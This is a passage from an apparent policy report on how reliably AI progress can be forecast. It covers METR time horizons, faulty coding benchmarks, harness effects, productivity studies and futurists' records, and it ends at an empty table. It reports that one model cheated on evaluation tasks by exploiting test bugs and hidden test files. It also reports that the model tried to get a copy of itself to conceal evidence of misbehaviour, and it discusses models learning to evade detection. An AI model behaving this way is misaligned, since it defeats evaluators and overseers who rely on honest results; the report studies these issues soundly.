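Counting doublings also assumes that each one is about equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but above that it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time estimated partly from the shorter tasks may understate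 how long later doublings will take.

METR's newest measurements support extending the curve for some kinds of work more than others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The dates in the table are therefore most credible for work that a computer can check.

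The writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In November 2026, he compared METR's curve with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on how often AI succeeded at their own staff's tasks. At 80% success, the time horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upward for faulty or ambiguous tasks. Estimates based on METR's curve were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

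Part of this gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. Naam's figures are still the better starting point for a planner who cares about work inside companies. If OpenAI's horizon was 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach a month in about November 2029. A three-year preparation that began in November 2026 would finish just in time. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon is growing more slowly than METR's curve, which would push the date even later.

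### Why the AI 2027 authors expect the curve to steepen

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also relies on METR's work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But the group does not expect a constant doubling time. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement, in which developers use AI to speed up the research that produces better AI.

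Narayanan and Kapoor think a gradual increase in automation is more likely than a singular moment when such a loop begins. The AI Futures Project replies that its own curves have no jumps but become very steep. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Starting from 12 hours, AI reaches a working month after about 13 months, instead of 15 with a constant four-month doubling time, and a working year after about 22 months instead of 30. At 40 months, the projected task length becomes infinite. Real horizons would not become infinite on schedule, but early data are still a poor guide to which curve is right, because the two stay close for about a year. They then separate while a three-year preparation would be under way.

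The best evidence for the loop so far comes from Anthropic. METR reviewed the company's internal data between August and October 2026, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Even a real doubling of pace would show only that AI now speeds up research, while the loop that the AI Futures Project expects requires the speed-up to keep growing.

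Early assessments of *AI 2027* conflict. Naam thinks its projected task lengths are more than 100 times too long for real research work, while the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says Anthropic's acceleration is several months ahead of the scenario.

The AI Futures Project also expects less warning than Narayanan and Kapoor, who point out that hospitals and courts have been slow to adopt complex models. The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. This is weak evidence about hospitals, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion has not handed over the decision. More important, the key users in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies can use a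 new model internally before anyone outside has seen it.

The AI Futures Project compares today's debate about unconfirmed AI risks with an early debate about COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that the world rarely changes so fast and that extending the curve depended on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China. The growthers were right, and the AI Futures Project concludes that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain of safety.

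That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show how often growthers are right. The AI Futures Project itself cites the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet as a false alarm. Forecasters in March 2020 also had daily case counts and a well-understood mechanism, contagion, to explain them. The criticism is a little unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not advise governments to ignore unconfirmed risks.

The AI Futures Project adds that preparation would make sense even if transformative AI were 25 to 200 years away. It lists problems that earlier generations could have prevented more cheaply, including climate change, government debt, antibiotic resistance and housing shortages. These examples support starting early, but they support forecasting less well, because people saw most of these problems coming for decades and still did too little.

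### Starting from the human brain

Forecasters can extend a trend only for tasks that AI already does to some extent. For other tasks, Ege Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) recommends estimating from first principles. Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil argues that anyone looking more than a few years ahead should not anchor on AI's present abilities, or even on how fast they are changing, because past forecasters who did so missed abilities that later became central. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks on which AI is already minimally competent.

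Erdil starts from the fact that the human brain can do all the cognitive tasks in question. He lists four things that would together be enough to build a neural network that does them too:

- *Computing power to run it.* The brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second.
- *Computing power to train it.* A person lives for about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, so a brain's worth of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations.
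- *Training data.* The network needs as much as a person takes in over a lifetime of learning.
- *A learning algorithm.* It should be much smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit based on the size of the human genome. Finding it should take far less than 10⁴⁵ operations, a physical limit on how much useful computation evolution could have done.

Erdil thinks developers already have the first three for most tasks, so the remaining question is when they will find the algorithm. He estimates the computation used so far at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations and expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. He assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between the present total and 10⁴⁵. Starting from 10³⁰, there are 15 factors of ten, and thousandfold growth covers three of them, which gives a 3/15 or 20% chance. He halves this in case his model is wrong,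 which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He considers this too low because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The starting total makes little difference. From 10²⁶, the chance is 3/19, or about 8% after halving. The assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely is much weaker. Erdil calls it conservative, but his only reason for it is that there is no easy way to narrow the range. If the likelihood instead rises steadily from zero at 10³⁰ to a peak at 10⁴⁵, because evolution's search is hard to shorten, the chance by 2030 is (3/15)², or 4%, and halving makes it 2%. If the likelihood falls steadily from a peak at 10³⁰ to zero at 10⁴⁵, the chance is 1 − (12/15)², or 36%, and halving makes it 18%. The argument about the brain gives no reason to prefer any of these shapes over the others.

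Erdil's estimate also relies on a trend, the projected thousandfold growth in how much computation developers will buy. Much of that computation will go into training and running models rather than searching for new learning algorithms, so the search may advance more slowly than he assumes.

Some decisions are clear even with a range of 2% to 18%. Suppose a preparation costs £10 million and is useful only if human-level AI arrives by 2030. At a probability of 2%, its expected benefit exceeds its cost if it would prevent more than £500 million of damage, and at 18% the threshold falls to about £56 million. If it would prevent £1 billion of damage, it is therefore worth its cost anywhere in the range. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such numbers is weaker here because the government is only spending money on a precaution.

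The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers, recommends policies robust to a range of outcomes, along with contingency plans for the most transformative ones. Writing such a plan takes little work compared with carrying it out, and having one lets a government act sooner if it needs to.

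## How well the present can be known

A plan based on what AI systems do now may be no safer than one based on a forecast if measurements of current systems are poor. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where people use AI heavily and can check many results automatically. Measurements of AI in other kinds of work are probably worse.

### Broken tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A model gets a project's code and a description of a fault, and its repair counts as correct only if it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 from 1,699 older ones, after three engineers had checked each one. AI companies then reported scores on the benchmark with most major releases.

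OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark for that purpose. Its engineers re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found that 59.4% had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In one case, the hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed.

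The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the apparent slowdown in AI progress may have been largely due to this limit on scores.

Models still solved some of the faulty problems, apparently because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI then used another model to question systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI's audit does not show whether bad tests lowered any given model's score more than memorised answers raised it.

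OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but later withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The best score had meanwhile reached 80.3%. By these counts, only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, so at least 8 to 14 points of that score must have come from broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests too lenient to catch an incomplete repair. In others, a model may have guessed a requirement that the instructions left out.

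OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral auditor. But it published examples that outsiders can check, and it reversed its own earlier advice after its second audit.

### One model, two scores

A sound test can still give very different results for the same model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

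The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the record when it grew long. On this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, far above its best score on the Standard harness. Its 99.9% result on the Provider Adapter harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% result on the Standard harness.

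OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to make sense of the game again every time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

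Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter harness to see how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The higher score is more useful to an official who wants to know what attackers could do with a model, because attackers will use whatever set-up works best. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world, so even a score of 99.9% is weak evidence of how well Astra would do a job.

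However, scores from different harnesses are not comparable. OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score as 99.9%, and many people, including TNW in its launch coverage, compared this with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol, which is still a very large improvement but smaller than the 13-fold difference suggested by the original comparison.

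### How should cheating count?

How testers score a result can matter even more than the harness. When METR (2026) tested Sol on its time horizon tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave a horizon of over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted.

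METR also left the attempts out, which gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because leaving them out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Long tasks are already scarce, with only 31 of the 228 in METR's current set taking people eight hours or more.

An increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is 4.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as 18 months of progress. METR's usual rule may understate what Sol can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates Sol's ability to do the intended work, although the ability to get into hidden test files matters to anyone worried about cyberattacks. METR considered none of the three figures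 robust.

### What users think AI does for them

Users can judge AI by their own experience, which is part of the case for demonstrations like AI Digest's. However, experience can mislead them about how much time AI saves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average and were paid $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

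The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

after adjusting for how difficult the tasks were. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed that it had cut it by 20%. In fact S was +19%, which means they took longer. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they needed about 119 minutes with it and thought they had needed 80. Outside experts did worse. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

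The developers judged fairly well how long one task would take compared with another, so their mistake was specific to AI. Screen recordings showed that when they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and more time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues caution that AI may have had unusually little to offer people who knew their projects so well, and that newer systems could do better. METR (2025) considered the trial much stronger evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their speed than that AI slows developers down.

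Such evidence goes out of date quickly and is hard to replace, as a follow-up that began in August 2025 shows. METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. For those ten, AI now appeared to reduce task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval that also included an increase.

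METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. METR thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but its data can't show by how much.

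Surveys avoid this problem but are again subject to developers' misjudgements. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The estimates for value may be lower because people use AI to do quickly things that were hardly worth doing. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two measures. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

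### More code, but how much more software?

Even a reliable measure of how fast people work would not show what AI does for the economy. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using Microsoft's records to see when many of them started using AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

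| Measure of output | After adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to do some of the work at each stage, such as reviewing code before its release. They model a stage with a formula that economists often use to combine two inputs. If X is the output of the previous stage, H is human effort and both have equal weight, the output of the stage is

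Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The number σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose X and H both start at 1. If AI doubles X, Y rises by 21%. If AI increases X without limit, Y rises by only 26%, because the reviewers can't keep up. These figures use equal weights for illustration, but the gain is limited for any weights as long as σ is below 1.

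Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including the Apple and Google app stores. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. They could not tell which, and they had no data on the software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have had a larger effect.

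Another study of GitHub, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and has raised developers' code contributions by just 3.6%. Much of the difference from the figures above probably comes from what the studies measure, since Demirer and colleagues estimate the effect on people who adopted the tools. But an official who asks how much AI has changed programming could get well-supported answers ranging from a 17-fold increase to no change. The small effect on finished software supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the economic effects of AI lag behind its capabilities. It also means an official who tracks only coding activity would badly overestimate those effects.

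### What outsiders do not see

AI developers also know things that outsiders learn late or never. In February 2023 Microsoft introduced Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* complains that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the decisions that led to them. Companies also have legal reasons to keep quiet. The paper quotes advice from a legal website that an engineer's email about a design fault may help the other side in a lawsuit.

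METR had better access to Sol than most outsiders get. OpenAI let it read the model's raw reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company, including times the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

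Some facts about a model may be hard to establish even with this access. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. Both a safe model and one that hides its misbehaviour well would have a clean record. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot distinguish the two, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

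Late disclosure also gives the government less time to prepare. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months and a company waits three months to report an incident, the newest models could by then complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as when the incident happened.

### Harms that leave little evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that the available evidence is systematically skewed towards harms that are easy to measure. For example, developers can readily detect openly hostile statements about a demographic group and train models not to make them, but the same models still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they associate with different people. Safety benchmarks do not reliably fill this gap. The paper cites a review which found that many of them mostly reflected a model's general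 capability, so a model could appear safer simply because it was more capable.

Casper and his co-authors also think that the available evidence is biased towards harms with precedents. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and they say those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if one launch in ten ended in disaster, there would be a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of nine successes in a row. A few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence against the risk of a rare one, especially if the systems in use change every few months.

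Bommasani and colleagues, who want strong evidence before governments adopt highly committal policies, have a partial reply. They propose, among other things, a taxonomy of risks, so that important ones do not go unstudied, followed by research on how much AI adds to each. On this view, the remedy for biased evidence is to collect what is missing, and a government that lowers its standard of evidence instead has no obvious way to tell a neglected danger from an imaginary one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* objects that such milestones are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have met them. It also criticises the Bommasani article for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to AI or technology companies.

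The two positions are closer than this exchange suggests. Casper and his co-authors accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone restrictions on what developers may do with AI. They object to postponing rules that would produce more information, and Bommasani and colleagues also want more information. The argument from bias is a persuasive reason not to treat missing evidence as evidence of safety, but it does not show how large any particular unmeasured harm is. Some errors about AI also lead people to overestimate it rather than become complacent. The developers in METR's trial thought AI was more useful than it was, and memorised answers make models look more capable than they are.

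### What happens to a trend when the data are wrong

Projections inherit all these errors, because forecasters fit their curves to the same measurements. Some errors distort a trend less than they distort a description of the present. As Kwa and colleagues noted, tasks that are too easy lengthen every time horizon together, so the doubling time is still right.

Measurement errors that grow over time distort a trend more than they distort a description of the present. Suppose that time horizons really double every six months, but that each year newer models benefit more from memorised answers, so that the measurements overstate time horizons by a further factor of two. The measured doubling time would be four months. A forecaster who extended that trend for three years would predict 512-fold growth, when the true figure was 64-fold. Someone who only described the present would be wrong only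 by the overstatement that had built up so far.

METR's figures for Sol show how much one measurement can affect the apparent rate of progress. METR published them four months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon. A line between the two models would show no growth if cheating counts as failure, a doubling about every seven weeks if METR leaves out the cheating attempts, and a doubling about every four weeks if cheating counts as success. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the latest measurements strongly influence judgments about whether progress is speeding up.

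Faulty tests can also suggest very different rates of progress. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by six points in six months, while the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months. Both benchmarks use real programming problems, but both have serious faults, so neither rate is a good basis for a forecast.

Better measurement would therefore help both camps, especially because testers sometimes use a trend to judge a present system. METR had no reliable time horizon for Sol, but still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading systems at software and research tasks. It based this judgement partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

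## How projections have fared

It is unclear how well anyone can forecast from even good measurements of today's AI systems. Reviewers can check hundreds of old technology predictions, and the scores they give individual predictors range from 3% to 100% correct. The scores vary partly because some predictions were much harder than others and partly because reviewers disagree about what counts as correct.

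### Famous futurists

Dan Luu, an engineer, wrote one of the harshest reviews of futurists' predictions. To avoid choosing predictors who suited his argument, he took them from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He graded predictions as written, so a near miss counted as a miss. He left out statements that something "may" happen because no event could prove them wrong. The predictions of several people on the list, including Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score. The table gives Luu's results for three people on the list who made enough clear predictions, and for two who were not on it.

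| Predictor | Share correct | Predictions graded |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Dixon | 10% | *Futurewise*, a book from 1998 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 7% | 59 predictions listed on Wikipedia |
| Michio Kaku | 3% | The first part of *Visions*, a book from 1997 |
| Steve Yegge (not on the list) | 50% | Nine predictions from 2004 |
| Bryan Caplan (not on the list) | 100% | 23 bets, by Caplan's own count |

Luu added Yegge and Caplan because nobody on the list had done well. He picked them from memory as people who had been right, and he acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. Their task was also easier. Yegge, a programmer, looked mostly five to ten years ahead in his own field. Caplan, an economist, waits for someone to make an unrealistic claim and then bets against it. Luu points out that someone using this method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely, which is too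 late for preparations that take years.

Kurzweil's admirers put his accuracy at 86%. Luu checked the list of predictions that one of them cited and found four of 59 correct. The correct ones tended to be safe, such as the prediction that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019.

Luu blames most of Kurzweil's misses on his habit of extending exponential growth and assuming that the growth itself would speed up. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year, so people would gain remaining life expectancy faster than they used it up. Luu found that it was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that the curve since 1950 was close to a straight line or flattening. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his date for reaching a gain of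 more than a year per year from 2011 to 2029.

Kurzweil also expected computer performance to grow faster than exponentially. He had fitted a curve to the sizes of computer components, and it bent upwards partly because of a single very old data point from before silicon chips. Chip engineers already expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop making processors much faster, and universities were teaching this to undergraduates. Transistors did shrink exponentially for decades, so Kurzweil's failure doesn't discredit every exponential forecast. But nobody could tell from the curve alone when the gains would end, and a planner who extends METR's curve of time horizons should ask people who build AI systems what sustains the trend.

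Luu's best examples of foresight are memos by Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other Microsoft executives in the 1990s, which became public through a court case. The executives expected the web browser to become a platform for other software, more important than any operating system. Luu could not score the memos because they give no dates, but he considers their predictions uncannily accurate and credits the executives' deep technical knowledge. Steve Ballmer, also at Microsoft, had equally good information but wrongly said the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share. The memos are weaker evidence than the futurists' failures, because Luu chose the memos knowing how things had turned out but chose the futurists without knowing their records.

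### A more generous review

Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, judged long-range predictions more kindly. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and critics asked how well earlier thinkers had predicted the future. He commissioned Arb Research, a small research firm, to grade the nonfiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The three had become famous for their stories, so their fame did not depend on these predictions having been right.

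Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and Karnofsky used the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, 44% of Asimov's predictions were right, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's. Gavin Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, sums up Arb's verdict: "They weren't great, but weren't terrible either." In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein's correct predictions included some very safe ones, such as that nobody would travel in time, and only one of his 17 difficult predictions with a clear result came true.

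Luu objects to this scoring. He counts near misses as wrong, and counting every ambiguous prediction as wrong lowers Asimov's score to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. He also found passages marked correct that he would not call predictions, including a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sport. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how well the writers predicted timing.

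Even on the stricter count, the three writers scored much higher than Luu's futurists, but the grades don't show which group forecast better, because nobody has a common measure of how difficult the predictions were. Karnofsky admits there is no clear benchmark for a good score and that others might read the same results differently.

Another old set of forecasts is easier to interpret because the forecasters stated their confidence. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that reviewers judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. The figure was about 80% in computers and communication, so it must have averaged well under half in the other fields.

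Karnofsky concludes that past forecasters were overconfident but could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. A government that took "very likely" to mean 90% would have been badly misled, but an innovation with a 45% chance of arriving can still justify a cheap precaution. Vague wording makes such mistakes more likely. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told the AI Policy Pod that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the US military chiefs told President Kennedy it had a "fair chance" of success. They meant less than 50%, but Kennedy thought they meant a higher probability.

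Karnofsky also expects today's AI forecasts to be better than Asimov's, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them and state their uncertainty as probabilities. Luu replies that a probability is only as reliable as its inputs. In one large model that Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) ranged from 34% to 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing power became. Luu says this crucial estimate came from someone who was not an expert on computer chips.

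### Experts and curves

These reviews assess forecasters, but planners also need to know which forecasting methods work. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method and the type of technology, were related to its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and forecasts of the near future were more accurate than forecasts of the distant future.

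Forecasts that drew on expert opinion had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that expert opinion is best for predicting whether something will happen and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. An official might therefore ask AI researchers which capabilities to prepare for, and use a trend to estimate when those capabilities will arrive.

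Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Suppose a government needs three years to prepare for an event and starts exactly three years before the forecast date. If its forecast is like those in the study, the event will arrive before the government is ready about half the time. The government can't correct for a known bias, since the errors go both ways, so it has to start earlier than the forecast suggests. How much earlier depends on how much harm being late would do.

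*BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) describes a larger, related study for the US Defense Department. Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numeric trends again did better than those based on opinion, and six of the eight methods were statistically more accurate than a random guess. But the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be right. They also had to drop forecasts that were too vague to check, so their results come from an unusually precise sample.

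Both of these studies and the reviewers of Kahn and Wiener's list found that forecasts about computers and autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others. That is encouraging for AI, although Fye and colleagues could not explain the difference from their data. New Space Economy suggests that such technologies provide more numbers to extrapolate from. If that is the reason, forecasts of AI's benchmark scores and costs would also be more accurate, but forecasts of its effects on jobs or crime probably would not.

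Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, made a more direct comparison of experts and curves. They took six energy technologies, generated forecasts using only the information available in various past years, and compared them with the costs observed in 2019. The curves were of two kinds. Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost fall by a constant percentage each year:

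c(t) = c₀ × e^(−mt).

Wright's law makes cost fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles:

c(x) = c₀ × (x/x₀)^(−b).

Here t is the time since the starting date, x is total production so far, and c₀ and x₀ are the starting values. If b is 0.32, each doubling of x lowers the cost by about 20%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 52%. Like Moore's law, METR's trend takes only the date as input. Wright's law also needs a forecast of production, but the planner can see from it what the cost depends on.

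Overall, the curves' forecasts were closer to the 2019 costs than the experts' were, and the actual costs fell within the curves' ranges more often. But both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which neither method had predicted.

In Meng and colleagues' projections for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than those from the curves, even though the experts had the worse record. Experts on other technologies have been similarly overconfident. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that actual values too often fall outside the ranges experts give.

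The six energy technologies provide fewer than six independent tests. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the paper's authors, cautioned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers one period and that the technologies are correlated. For example, the same policies could have made both solar panels and batteries cheaper.

Technologies too new to have a history also have no curves to extend. One solution is to ask experts only about what they can judge well. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each one needs customising. Researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for similar technologies. When they tested the method on solar and wind power, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with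 actual costs. A similar approach to AI might have experts describe a task, for example how easily a computer can check the result, and then use the rate of progress on comparable tasks, though nobody has shown that this would work as well for AI.

Luu quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of experts' predictions about political and economic events declined toward chance about five years out. Luu thinks it is easier to predict whether a trend will continue than to answer the questions Tetlock studied. In 1980, for instance, someone could reasonably have guessed that computers would keep getting smaller and faster, but hardly anyone could have predicted the coincidences that set off the Arab Spring. Planning for AI involves both kinds of question. The growth of time horizons is a trend, while the first large AI-run cyberattack would depend partly on the decisions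 of a few people.

### The 2022 tournament

The best test of AI forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the estimates of extinction risk that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the AI results that actually occurred:

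| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
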